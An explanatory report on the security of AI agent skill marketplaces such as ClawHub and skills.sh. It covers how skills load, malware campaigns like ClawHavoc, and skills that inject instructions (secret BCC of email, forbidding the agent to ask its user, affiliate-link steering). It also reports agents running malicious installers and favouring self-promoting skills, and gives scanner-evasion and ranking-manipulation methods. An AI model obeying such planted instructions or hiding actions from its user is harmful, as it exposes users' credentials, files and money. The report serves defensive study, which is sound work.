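# Security of shared skills, tools and models in AI agent marketplaces

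## What do agent marketplaces hold, and how does an agent use it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending email, to complete a task. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026 and that people run on their own computers. Agents start out with broad knowledge but know little about specifics, such as how one company files its invoices or how to fill in a PDF form. Users fill these gaps by installing extra components, many of them written by strangers. People publish and find these components on services called registries or marketplaces.

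This arrangement is convenient, but it exposes users to an old risk, the supply-chain attack, which harms them through a component they trust and install. Agent marketplaces drew such attacks early. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the first findings about malicious campaigns on OpenClaw's marketplace came out in February 2026.

A language model decides what to do based on the text in its context, which includes the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), any file or web page the agent has opened, and the output of the last command. The model reads all of this as one long text and cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those a stranger left in a document. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text where the model will read it, so that the model follows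 the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. This matters for marketplaces because much of what they distribute is text written for a model's context.

### The assets

An asset here is anything in this ecosystem worth protecting. The most common asset on the new marketplaces is the skill, a folder that an agent loads to do a particular job. It contains an instruction file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. SKILL.md opens with a short block of metadata giving the skill's name and a description of when to use it, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December (Anthropic, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, 2025). The front page of one large marketplace, skills.sh, now lists twenty compatible agents.

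Many skills contain no code. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected skills from three marketplaces and from GitHub, the code-hosting site. It found at least one script in 44.1% of the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and in 11.8% to 15.7% of those in the other collections. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scored 6,309 listings for how much damage each could do, and 3,128 scored zero. These were style guides, reference material and general advice.

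A plugin is an installable package for an agent that may bundle skills, tool connections and automatic commands. For example, *RADAAR*, a plugin listed on ClawHub, connects an agent to a social media management service through 94 tools, including ones that schedule posts and send messages from the user's inbox. The user pastes in an API key (a secret string that a service accepts as proof of identity), and the plugin forwards every tool call to the company's server.

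That server is an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The server first sends the agent a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it expects. These descriptions go into the model's context, and the model reads them to pick a tool. The server then does the work and sends back a result, which also goes into the context. Its operator therefore writes text that the model reads both before and after every action. The server's code often runs on a machine that someone else administers, while a skill's scripts run on the user's own machine. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish MCP servers from skills, although many people run MCP servers locally. Skills and servers also work together, and *SkillScreen* (2026)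 describes skills as the part that explains to an agent how to use the tools it has.

Models are also shared. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a publisher can upload to a hub such as Hugging Face for others to download and run. The weights come with configuration files that specify how the loading software should assemble the network, cut text into the units the model processes, and lay out a conversation before the model receives it. Some packages also include code that the loading software executes. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by looking at its weights. The configuration files are readable, but few people who download a model open them.

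Agents and publishers also have things worth stealing. Agents hold the credentials (passwords, API keys, access tokens) they need for most of their work, and they handle their users' mail, documents and source code. Whoever controls a publisher's account can send a new version of a popular skill to everyone who updates it. Credentials sometimes end up in published skills, where Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 that still worked, including keys for NVIDIA and Google services.

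### One skill from publication to use

Anthropic's example skill lets its model Claude fill in PDF forms. The skill's folder holds SKILL.md, two other text files (reference.md and forms.md), and a Python script that reads a PDF and extracts its form fields. Suppose an independent author writes a similar skill and publishes it on ClawHub.

The author uploads the folder under a name and a version number. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the marketplace's documentation, anyone can do this if their GitHub account is old enough to pass a check. OpenClaw Lab's *ClawHub* explains that the marketplace then stores the files, reads the metadata and adds the skill to its search index. Automated checks run on the release, and moderators can later hide it or ban its owner. At this stage the author controls all of the skill's text, including the description, while the marketplace controls whether anyone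 else can see it.

A user looking for help with PDF forms now searches the catalog. The results show each author's description alongside ClawHub's download counts, star counts and summary of security scans. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) recorded all 65,175 listings visible on 22 June 2026 and found that 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. The top tenth of listings accounted for 46.93% of all downloads, while the median listing had 515. Anyone who stars or comments on a listing outside that top tenth is quite likely the first to do so. At this stage, nothing from the listings has run or used anyone's permissions.

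Installing a skill copies its folder to the place where the agent looks for skills. The installer does this with the user's own permissions, and ClawHub's command-line program records which version it installed. Pandey and colleagues point out that the user approves only the copy; no screen asks for specific permissions, as a phone does before an app can use the camera. The user owns the copied files and can read or edit them. The next update will bring in whatever the author has published since.

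When a new session starts, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt but does not load the skills' instructions yet. Anthropic calls this staged loading "progressive disclosure". It saves space in the model's limited context, since most skills are irrelevant to most tasks. It also means that a few lines written by a stranger are in the system prompt in every session, even when the skill they describe is irrelevant to the task.

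Then the user asks the agent to complete a tax form. The model compares the request with the skill descriptions, judges that the PDF skill fits, and reads the full SKILL.md into its context. SKILL.md lists forms.md as the file with form-filling instructions, so the agent opens that file too, but not reference.md. The model bases these choices on what the skill's author wrote. Because the agent fetches material only on demand, Anthropic describes the amount an author can bundle as "effectively unbounded". Reading SKILL.md alone is therefore not enough to check a skill, and Anthropic advises auditing all the bundled files before using skills from less trusted sources.

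Finally, the agent runs the Python script, which it can do without loading the code into its context. The model sees the resulting list of form fields but may never see the code, which saves effort and gives the same result every time. In the simplest case, the author's code runs in the agent's session with the user's permissions, including access to the session's files, network connection and credentials. A script that only needs to open one PDF can then reach everything the user can.

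How far this holds depends on the agent's host, meaning the software and machine around the model. Xiong and Zhang note that the same skill text can carry different powers in two deployments, because a host may confine what runs in it or ask before each command. Pandey and colleagues show that the skill format's apparent permission list, an optional field in which the author names tools, offers little protection. The field pre-approves those tools, and in at least one major agent it removes the confirmation prompts for them while leaving every other tool available. Nobody checks what the author enters. Of 6,061 listings with readable metadata, only 770 declared anything, and 457 of those understated what their contents could do. Phone apps and browser extensions, by contrast, have historically asked for more permissions than they needed, because the system would block whatever they had not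 requested. Skills are not blocked from using undeclared tools, so an author loses nothing by leaving the field blank.

### Marketplaces that host and marketplaces that index

ClawHub stores the files it lists, while Skills.sh, a directory run by the web-hosting company Vercel, only links to repositories that the skills' authors control, usually on GitHub. Authors don't upload skills to the directory. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, it indexes every public skill that people install through Vercel's open installer and ranks the entries by install count. Partner companies audit the skills, and the directory drops those that fail every partner's audit, but Vercel says it "cannot guarantee the quality or security of every skill". A third marketplace, SkillsDirectory, also links to outside repositories but moderates submissions.

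This difference determines who can change a skill after people have started to trust it. On a hosting marketplace, each change is a new version, which the operator can scan and, if necessary, withdraw for everyone. On an index, the author edits the repository, and the next person to install the skill gets the new text without any action by the index operator. The operator can remove the entry, but the files stay in the repository. Repositories also move and disappear. When Holzbauer and colleagues tried to download the skills listed on the indexes, 21,800 were no longer at the listed location, and 188 repositories had gone private or required a login.

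The contents of agent marketplaces are hard to count. The table lists figures with their dates, including a snapshot of ClawHub from *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), a crawl of the same marketplace from *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), and the live counter on Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, the front page of skills.sh. SkillsMP is another index of skills on GitHub.

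| Marketplace | Date | Skills | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub (hosts) | 9 March 2026 | 18,412 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| ClawHub | 20 March 2026 | 33,399 (reconstructed) | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 20 April 2026 | 66,157 | *From Instructions to Exploits* |
| ClawHub | 22 June 2026 | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 14 July 2026 | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | paper of November 2026 | 85,130 (crawled) | Yang and colleagues |
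| skills.sh (indexes) | 9 March 2026 | 86,800 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| skills.sh | 23 September 2026 | 1,522,971 | Vercel |
| SkillsDirectory (indexes) | 9 March 2026 | 36,109 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| SkillsMP (indexes) | January 2026 | 73,193 | Liu and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | paper of November 2026 | over 4 million skill files | Yang and colleagues |

The two ClawHub figures for March are for dates eleven days apart, and growth explains only part of the gap between them. March was the marketplace's busiest month, and 26,229 of the listings still visible in June dated from it. At that pace, eleven days would add about 9,000 skills, several thousand fewer than the gap. Part of the remainder is probably due to Xiong and Zhang reconstructing their March figure later from creation dates and an archive, so that it includes skills that had since disappeared. They describe the boom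 as past its peak by early summer, but the later crawl found a quarter more skills than their July count, which suggests that growth slowed and then continued.

The indexes' totals in the millions call for more caution, because an index counts copies of the same skill file and an all-time counter is unlikely to fall. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded 296,389 skills from their four sources, and 238,180 remained after they removed duplicates across sources. Skills.sh grew from 86,800 to 1.5 million entries in six months, but the number of distinct skills may be much smaller. Even so, no team of human reviewers could read them all.

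### How a skill differs from a software package

Skill marketplaces closely resemble npm and PyPI, the public registries from which programmers have long installed other people's JavaScript and Python code. In both cases, almost anyone can publish, and users can install what they find with one command. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 74.8% of malicious PyPI packages reached end users. Skills inherit some of this risk directly, since 2,871 of the 6,309 listings that Pandey and colleagues examined depend on outside components. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of the entire ClawHub registry, treats these familiar weaknesses separately from attacks that apply only to agents.

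Liu and colleagues name two differences from the older ecosystems. One is that plain language can be the attack. Yang and colleagues distinguish a code channel, where the harm is in a bundled script, from an instruction channel, where it is in the prose that the agent reads and follows. In their example, a skill for summarizing spreadsheet data gives a sensible procedure but ends with an instruction to upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. The skill's folder need not contain a malicious program. The same instruction in an npm package's manual would do nothing unless a person read it and trusted it enough to comply, but an agent may comply because its job is to follow the manual.

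The other difference, as Pandey and colleagues describe it, is that an installed skill gains no new privilege but does gain the authority to direct the agent, session after session, without asking each time. Skills run with privileges the user has already granted, so an attacker doesn't need to break in first, though an npm package can also run code with its user's permissions. The agent may have access to a mailbox, a browser and a set of API keys, and it will improvise if its first attempt fails. Snyk, a company that audits skills for Vercel, calls this a "fundamentally different trust model" from that of traditional package management. Snyk sells a product in this area, but the academic work supports it on this point.

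Estimates of how much access skills use agree only roughly. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of their listings could run shell commands, which include almost any command on the machine. They also found evidence that 35% could read files, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could reach credentials. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of ClawHub skills for signs of such access and found shell commands in 58.08% and network access in 57.06%. Both studies' figures describe what a skill's contents suggest it could do. When Pandey and colleagues ran their listings in an isolated test environment, they saw only 518, about one in twelve, use a shell, though a single short session exercises little of what a skill contains. Their sample also left out the most popular skills and the ones nobody installs. A cautious reading is that a large share of skills, perhaps half, can do serious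 damage if something goes wrong, but that most of them do no such damage on a given day.

### Three kinds of harm

Things can go wrong in three ways. The most obvious is a tampered asset, one that somebody wrote or altered to harm the users who install it. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes public marketplaces as "flooded with fake skills". Tampered assets also include models with hidden flaws and MCP servers whose tool descriptions contain instructions that users never see.

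Theft, by contrast, harms the owner. Someone copies a skill or model weights that took money and expertise to make, or takes a working API key from a published folder and runs up charges on it. The owner can be slow to notice, partly because the asset may keep working normally. A stolen publisher account is worse, because the thief can use it to tamper with everything published under that name.

The third harm is misuse, which requires neither a flaw in the asset nor theft. Marketplaces carry skills that package tools for breaking into computer systems. These tools have legitimate users, mainly testers whom companies hire to find weaknesses in their systems, but attackers can download the same files. In the sample of Pandey and colleagues, such skills made up roughly a third of the 345 listings with any sign of a threat. The researchers call it a policy question whether a marketplace should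 carry them.

An outsider can also use a benign skill to harm its user. Pandey and colleagues counted 628 listings that combine access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. They saw no leaks from these listings, but the combination is enough for a prompt injection to work. A sentence planted in a web page or an email could direct the agent to collect the data and send it out, even though the skill works exactly as its author intended. Reviewers who look only for malice will pass skills like these because the skills aren't malicious. Of the 1,621 listings that scored as highly or critically exposed, 1,306 had a benign verdict. The researchers also read 140 randomly chosen benign listings in full and found no hidden attacks.

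## How does a malicious skill take control of an agent?

A malicious skill can do harm through its scripts, which Liu and colleagues call a code-level attack, or through the text of SKILL.md, which they call an instruction-level attack.

Code-level attacks are ordinary malware delivered through a skill. In one study, a skill called math-calculator offers to do arithmetic, but its script opens a reverse shell, a connection over which the attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. Koi, a security company, found a similar backdoor in two skills for searching Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The backdoor was around line 180, among hundreds of lines of what looked like working search code, and it opened during normal searches. Koi says it was put there because reviewers tend to check installation steps and other obvious entry points. Even a wary model may not notice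 such an attack, because the agent may run a script that the model never reads.

An instruction-level attack can work without malicious code. Email Skill, another case Liu and colleagues describe, contains an instruction to add the attacker's address to the hidden BCC field of outgoing mail without asking or telling the user. Slack Bridge contains an instruction not to use the tool that lets the agent ask its user questions.

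An attacker usually needs a flaw to break into a conventional program, such as a permission check that fails on unusual input. Email Skill doesn't need one, because the user has already connected the agent to a mailbox, the agent is meant to follow the skills it loads, and hidden copies are a normal feature of email. The mail provider sees only messages from the user's own account. Snyk points out that a skill can also use the agent to reach messaging accounts and memory that lasts across sessions. Even if the model's obedience is considered a flaw, developers can't patch it like a bug, because skills only work if the agent follows them. Developers can train a model to detect instructions that its user would object to, but models differ in how well they do this.

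### The ClawHavoc campaign

The campaign Koi named ClawHavoc used text to deliver code. In early 2026 Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious, 335 of them apparently from a single operation. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. The security site OpenSourceMalware had reported on skills that used the same server, and *Technical Report* (2026) credits the site with documenting the first coordinated malware campaign against users of Claude Code and OpenClaw.

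The attackers began by filling ClawHub with skills that people were likely to look for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social media tools, 34 Polymarket bots and 28 automatic updaters, many of them near-duplicates with random letters added to their names. Another 29 skills imitated ClawHub's own command-line program. A few of these had misspelled names, but most used the correct name with a random suffix. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes one of these imitations, which had 7,743 downloads. Its description advertised "advanced caching and compression", which Snyk reads as bait for developers tired of slow tools. ClawHub removed the skill on 3 February. Later that day, Snyk found that the attacker had returned under a slightly different name, and the new listing soon had nearly 100 installations.

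Each skill had professional-looking documentation, including a "Prerequisites" section. According to this section, the skill would not work until the user installed another program. SKILL.md held only this text and a link, so the malware itself was never on ClawHub.

On Windows the link led to a password-protected archive, with the password printed next to it. Koi found a trojan that records keystrokes inside the archive, which was encrypted so that antivirus software couldn't scan it. On a Mac the link led to a page with a command to paste into the terminal. The command displayed a harmless-looking web address while it decoded a second, hidden command, which fetched a script from the attackers' server. That script downloaded and started the credential stealer. Unit 42 points out that the intermediate page let the attackers swap the malware without editing the published skill.

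If the model complied, the agent could read the page, run the command and start the malware without a person's help. Trend Micro, a security company that studied 39 closely related skills, tried the Mac version of the attack with two models behind OpenClaw. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized the trick and stopped, while GPT-4o either installed the fake program silently or kept prompting the user to install it. Developers have since replaced both models, and Trend Micro doesn't give a number of trials, so the comparison shows only that the model's response could determine whether the attack went ahead.

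The stealer then needed the user to type their password into a fake dialog box. macOS also asked the user to let the program control Finder, the Mac's file manager, unless they had already given OpenClaw that permission, as Trend Micro thinks many users might have. The operating system's security check had rejected the file, which had no valid developer signature, so a user who reached this point had ignored at least one warning. Trend Micro interprets this as the attackers using the agent as a trusted go-between. People are wary of strange downloads, but here the request came from an assistant they had set up themselves.

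The stealer was Atomic, or AMOS, which criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to Trend Micro, it collected:

- the Mac's user name and password, and the passwords, certificates and private keys in Apple's keychain
- Apple Notes, and documents, spreadsheets and PDFs from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders
- password vaults from the program KeePass
- cookies, saved passwords and stored credit cards from 19 browsers
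- data from more than 150 cryptocurrency wallets
- Telegram and Discord messages.

AMOS packed the files into an archive and uploaded them to the attackers. Trend Micro's sample did not take .env files, even though developers often keep API keys for language models in them. AMOS was designed to steal from Mac users in general, and earlier versions had spread through pirated software, so skills were a new way to deliver it. By contrast, an unrelated skill in Koi's audit posed as a weather tool, read the agent's own configuration file and sent the contents to an outside address.

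Unit 42 reports that ClawHavoc's fake updaters also created a scheduled task, which kept the attackers' connection alive after the user deleted the skill. The variant that Trend Micro analyzed, however, had no way to keep itself running on the system.

### Data Thieves and Agent Hijackers

Liu and colleagues studied a broader sample than one campaign. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from two indexes and searched them for suspicious patterns, using a language model to judge the skills' prose. They ran the 4,287 matches in sandboxes containing fake credentials, because many honest skills read API keys and theft can only be detected when the keys are sent somewhere they shouldn't be. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious.

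The researchers labeled 632 "vulnerabilities" in those 157 skills, or 4.03 per skill. The term is misleading because each one is an instance of an attack technique in the skill itself, such as harvesting credentials or running a script from a remote server, rather than a weakness that an outsider could exploit. Four-fifths of the skills contained at least three, which the researchers take as evidence of intent because that many would rarely occur in one skill by accident.

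Attacks usually start in a skill's text but often do their damage through code. The study found 84.2% of the techniques (532 of 632) in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in scripts. By the paper's own categories, though, only 209 of the 632 work by manipulating the agent or drawing data out of its context. At least 323 of the techniques in SKILL.md were therefore something else, such as a line that leads to a remote download, as in ClawHavoc.

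The researchers found two types of malicious skill. Data Thieves, 110 of the 157, run remote scripts and don't try to override the agent's instructions. They usually gather credentials and send them out. Agent Hijackers, 16 of the 157, override the agent's instructions and run no remote scripts. Their creators want control of the agent more than its data. One of them, AI Truthfulness Enforcer, poses as a safety tool and describes its rules as impossible to bypass, which may appeal to users who worry about safety.

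Only eight skills combined remote scripts with overridden instructions, compared with the roughly 18 expected if the two techniques were independent. The paper reports this negative correlation as an odds ratio of 0.11, where 1 would mean no association.

A single actor published 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), and Liu and colleagues warn that this skews their totals. The actor made the skills from a template, with each one impersonating a different brand, across 15 industries. All of them contained the same 26 lines, including the assurance "Your credentials, your choice", and installed a remote script. At least 83 combined credential harvesting with remote execution, as Data Thieves do. Even if all eight mixed skills came from this actor, the actor would still account for 75 of the 110 Data Thieves, so the type largely describes one operation. The distinction between types is still useful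 to defenders, because software that watches for downloads and stolen keys will miss a skill that only redirects the agent.

A few skills fit neither type. One, Plan Refine, rerouted the agent's requests to its language model through the attacker's server, where the attacker could read every prompt and document. Another was a 98.3% identical copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill, with three added lines instructing the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files.

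### Fraud through ordinary actions

After the February reports, ClawHub began screening skills with outside scanners. Unit 42 then looked for malicious skills that still got through between February and May 2026 and found five.

Three of the malicious skills reused parts of ClawHavoc. Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a charting service for investors, and used the ClawHavoc prerequisite with a new server and a new stealer. The third, omnicogg, delivered AMOS from the original ClawHavoc server. Its author put the malicious command at the top of a README file and then added 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files.

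The other two skills made money without stealing passwords. The first, money-radar, offered advice on foreign brokers, banks, crypto exchanges and money transfers to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its SKILL.md required the agent to start by fetching a list of about 60 products from a website the publisher controlled, and to always use the links in that list, which were affiliate links that pay a commission to whoever refers the customer. The agent produced the recommendation as well as the link, and the user received it as expert advice, whereas affiliate fraud normally hijacks a link that someone was about to click anyway. The publisher could change the products at any time by editing the list.

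The second skill, letssendit, recruited agents into the launch of a meme token, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate. Each agent followed SKILL.md and paid some of its user's cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought the new token at its lowest price before giving the agents any, a practice known as front-running. When the token then went on public sale, outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, and the operator could sell to them at a profit. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme run through a network of agents. It doesn't report how many people lost money to either skill, or how much, so the two cases are better evidence that such attacks are possible than of how much harm they have done.

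A skill that steals passwords is easy to classify as malware because the theft is wrong whatever the skill's description says. Someone who installs a trading assistant doesn't want it to send their keychain to a stranger. The theft also leaves traces that software can recognize, such as a known malicious program or a fake credential that turns up on someone else's server.

Each step money-radar takes is legitimate on its own. Many skills fetch data from the web, users installed this one to get financial recommendations, and many respectable comparison sites earn their income from affiliate commissions. Users are deceived if they mistake a sales list for independent advice, which depends on what the publisher disclosed and what the users understood. The instruction to use the referral links was in SKILL.md, where anyone could read it. Part of Unit 42's case against the skill is a conventional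 clue, that the website had appeared in earlier malware campaigns, and a publisher using a website without that history would have been harder to accuse.

User consent does not settle whether letssendit is malicious. A payment skill may legitimately spend money, and a user who likes to gamble on tokens might have agreed to join. But the people who bought the token afterwards never installed the skill or agreed to anything. Whether the launch was fraudulent depends on the operator's plans and on financial law, neither of which a scanner can find in the skill's text files.

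Liu and colleagues define a skill as malicious if its author evidently intended abuse and it shows one of six behaviors, among them credential theft and functions that a user could not infer from the description. A skill that steals a key clearly meets this definition. A secret commission might count as a hidden function, but a disclosed one would not, even though the agent would do the same thing in both cases. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. To catch a skill like money-radar without outside help, a marketplace would need a rule on disclosure and conflicts of interest, and people to judge borderline cases.

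### Getting a skill chosen

A malicious skill does nothing until someone installs it, so attackers work hard to get theirs chosen. The simplest way is to copy a popular skill. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company AIR calls TrojanPony. Since July 2026, the attacker has published "improved" versions of well-known coding skills such as ponytail. The copies included a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which installed a trojan by loading a malicious file from the same folder. GitHub no longer hosts the original account, but on 26 November AIR still counted 487 public repositories containing the malware. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies of a project that any GitHub user can make. *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家,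 adds that the fakes kept the original functions, so users had little reason to suspect anything.

Popularity is also easy to fake. Five of the TrojanPony repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and AIR's researchers suspect the attacker inflated that number. According to Check Point Research, networks of fake accounts probably supplied the stars, forks, ratings and downloads in a campaign unrelated to skills. Some samples in that campaign even had "safe" comments on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. An attacker may not need many stars. Island, another security company, found a fake copy of awesome-claude-skills, a collection with more than 67,000 stars. The copy had 63 stars and 18 forks, which Island considers enough to look established at a glance. Most ClawHub listings had no stars in June, so even a handful would stand out there.

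A search engine ranks the skills, and an agent may then pick one from the results by reading their descriptions. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested how easily a skill's author can influence both steps by changing only the text of SKILL.md. They used 100 real ClawHub skills, the top 20 in each of five categories (email, travel, tax, health and prompts), and did not publish any altered versions.

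The researchers' search experiment used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search engine can then rank skills by how close their numbers are to those of the query. For each skill, the researchers made a copy with a short string of words added at the end, about 1% of the length of an average SKILL.md. To find the string, a small language model proposed next words, the embedding model scored each version against a query such as "travel", and the program kept the best four and repeated this up to 20 times. An attacker can do this using only the scores, without knowing how the embedding model works inside. The resulting strings look like loose lists of keywords.

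On an OpenAI embedding model, the altered copy of a skill scored higher than its original in 86.14% of cases. This figure, the paper's pairwise win rate, can make the attack look stronger than it is, because the copy only has to beat its original by any margin. Rankings are a better measure of what an attacker gains. When the researchers ranked each altered skill against the top 20 in its category, it reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%. Unaltered skills would average 50% and 15%, since there are 20 of them for 20 places. Strings built for other embedding models still beat the original about 80% of the time on OpenAI's model, but they put the skill in the top three in only 14% to 24% of cases, close to the 15% average for unaltered skills. An attacker therefore does much better with access to scores from the marketplace's own search.

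Real marketplaces also use popularity in their rankings. Saha and colleagues imitated ClawHub's ranking with a score that adds word match, embedding similarity and 0.08 × log(1 + downloads). With 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, the altered skills still beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. With no downloads, they beat newly published skills 94% of the time at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the competitors had gained downloads by then. The logarithm makes early downloads count far more than later ones. The first 579 add as much to the score as the next 335,000 or so, so an attacker who fakes a few hundred gets much of the benefit of real popularity.

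In the selection experiment, the researchers had an agent choose between two skills that did the same thing, one of which had an extra sentence in its description. That sentence was an exaggeration of what the skill could do, a command to prefer it, a claim that its author kept it up to date, or an assurance that it was safe. With 100 skills, four kinds of sentence and five user requests per skill, there were 2,000 trials for each of four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B. On average, the agents chose the skill with the extra sentence in 77.6% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. All four models favored it, and exaggeration and direct commands worked best.

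One boastful sentence can most easily sway a choice between nearly identical skills, because even a slight preference decides it. It would probably count for less in a real search, where the candidates differ in quality and fit. But a copied skill is nearly identical to the original it competes with, and TrojanPony's "improved" is the same kind of claim. Saha and colleagues tested search and selection separately, so nobody yet knows how often a skill that manipulates both would end up on a user's machine.

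## How common are malicious skills, and can scanners find them?

Estimates of how many skills are malicious range from about one in 630 to one in eight. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among the 98,380 they collected in January 2026, and Koi soon afterwards counted 341 among the 2,857 then on ClawHub. Larger percentages also circulate, but they are for skills that have a weakness or that a scanner has flagged.

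Most of those larger numbers come from two other studies. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an automated detector over 31,132 skills. Their team overlaps with the one that confirmed the 157. Snyk's *Technical Report* covers all 3,984 skills ClawHub had ever hosted as of 3 February 2026. Snyk's blog post about the same study is not separate evidence.

| Study | Date of sample | Sample | What it counted | Result |
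|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | 31,132 skills from two indexes, skills.rest and SkillsMP | Any vulnerability, deliberate or not | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 skills from the same two indexes | Malicious behavior seen in a test run and confirmed by two people | 157 (0.16%) |
| *Technical Report* | 3 February 2026 | 3,984 skills ever hosted on ClawHub | A critical issue, according to a scanner | 534 (13.4%) |
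| *Technical Report* | 3 February 2026 | The same | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Koi | Early 2026 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi | 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | Malicious | 824 (about 7.7%) |

### Why the counts differ

Much of the spread comes from what counts as a "vulnerability". *Agent Skills in the Wild* uses the word for deliberate malware, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and patterns that might enable harm, such as overly broad file access. Its detector could not tell these apart. It counted a skill as vulnerable if the skill installed another component without specifying an exact version, which is poor practice but not in itself an attack. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, largely because their legitimate work resembles an attack.

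The same study found that 5.2% of skills, or about 1,600, contained patterns that "strongly suggest malicious intent." A team with some of the same members later ran the suspicious skills from a collection three times as large and confirmed only 157 as malicious. The difference probably arose partly because the patterns were a poor guide to intent and partly because the test runs missed many malicious skills.

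Snyk's figures show how easily a weakness can be misreported as an attack. Its scanner found at least one issue, of any severity, in 1,467 skills, but the issues it flags include direct access to money, which any payment tool has. The title of Snyk's blog post, as Holzbauer and colleagues cite it, included the phrase "1467 Malicious Payloads", while the technical report gives 76. This is an underestimate, because the researchers did not have time to read every skill their scanner flagged. Koi counted 341 in nearly the same catalog at nearly the same time, which is between the 76 that Snyk confirmed and the 534 that its scanner rated critical.

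Mass campaigns explain most of the remaining gap. All but six of Koi's 341 skills belonged to ClawHavoc, the campaign that used fake prerequisites to install malware. Without it, the rate on ClawHub would have been 6 in 2,522, or 0.24%. Without one publisher's 85 skills, Liu and colleagues' total falls to 72 in 98,295, or 0.07%. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collects 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, including some that the marketplace had already deleted, and reports that two accounts had published 81% of them. These rates depend mostly on whether someone had recently uploaded malicious skills in bulk, so they are a poor guide to the next month's rate.

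Deletions, by contrast, lower the counts. Liu, Wang and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills, 17.3% of those they first collected, because the repositories no longer existed. They warn that malicious skills were probably overrepresented among these. Snyk avoided the problem by working from a historical copy of ClawHub. Koi's later figure may mix the two approaches, since it compares all the malicious skills found to date with the size of the marketplace on one day.

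Reported percentages of malicious skills can also be based on the wrong registry size. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeats a March 2026 statement by the technology company Cisco that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 skills, "roughly 20% of the registry". That implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, but ClawHub had more than 10,700 by mid-February and 18,412 on 9 March.

None of these studies measures how many people installed something malicious, even though one popular skill can matter more than hundreds that nobody installs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the security company Zenity found a single family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads in the summer of 2026. But download counts are unreliable because attackers can inflate them.

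In a more recent analysis, published in October 2026, VirusTotal examined 35,878 submitted skills, according to its follow-up from the same month, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). Submissions are not a random sample of any marketplace, since people tend to submit skills they already distrust and a marketplace may submit everything it hosts. They are useful for studying how attacks work but a poor basis for estimating how common attacks are.

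### Four ways to examine a skill

Antivirus software traditionally compares a file with the signatures of known malware, and VirusTotal does this with many antivirus engines at once. This method rarely flags an ordinary file by mistake, but it can only detect files that contain a known signature. In February 2026, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills found within a few days. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, many of them contained no malicious code and instead told the agent to download it.

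Other scanners apply fixed rules to a skill's text and code, looking for signs such as credential names, encoded text or phrases that tell an agent to ignore its instructions. NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks for 71 such patterns. Rules took well under a second per skill in Ou and colleagues' tests and give the same answer every time, but they don't account for context. Liu and colleagues examined false alarms from Cisco's rule-based scanner and found that it had flagged a standard Python function for preparing text searches because its name resembles that of a function that can run code. The scanner had also flagged made-up passwords in test files as leaks and routine cleanup commands as sabotage.

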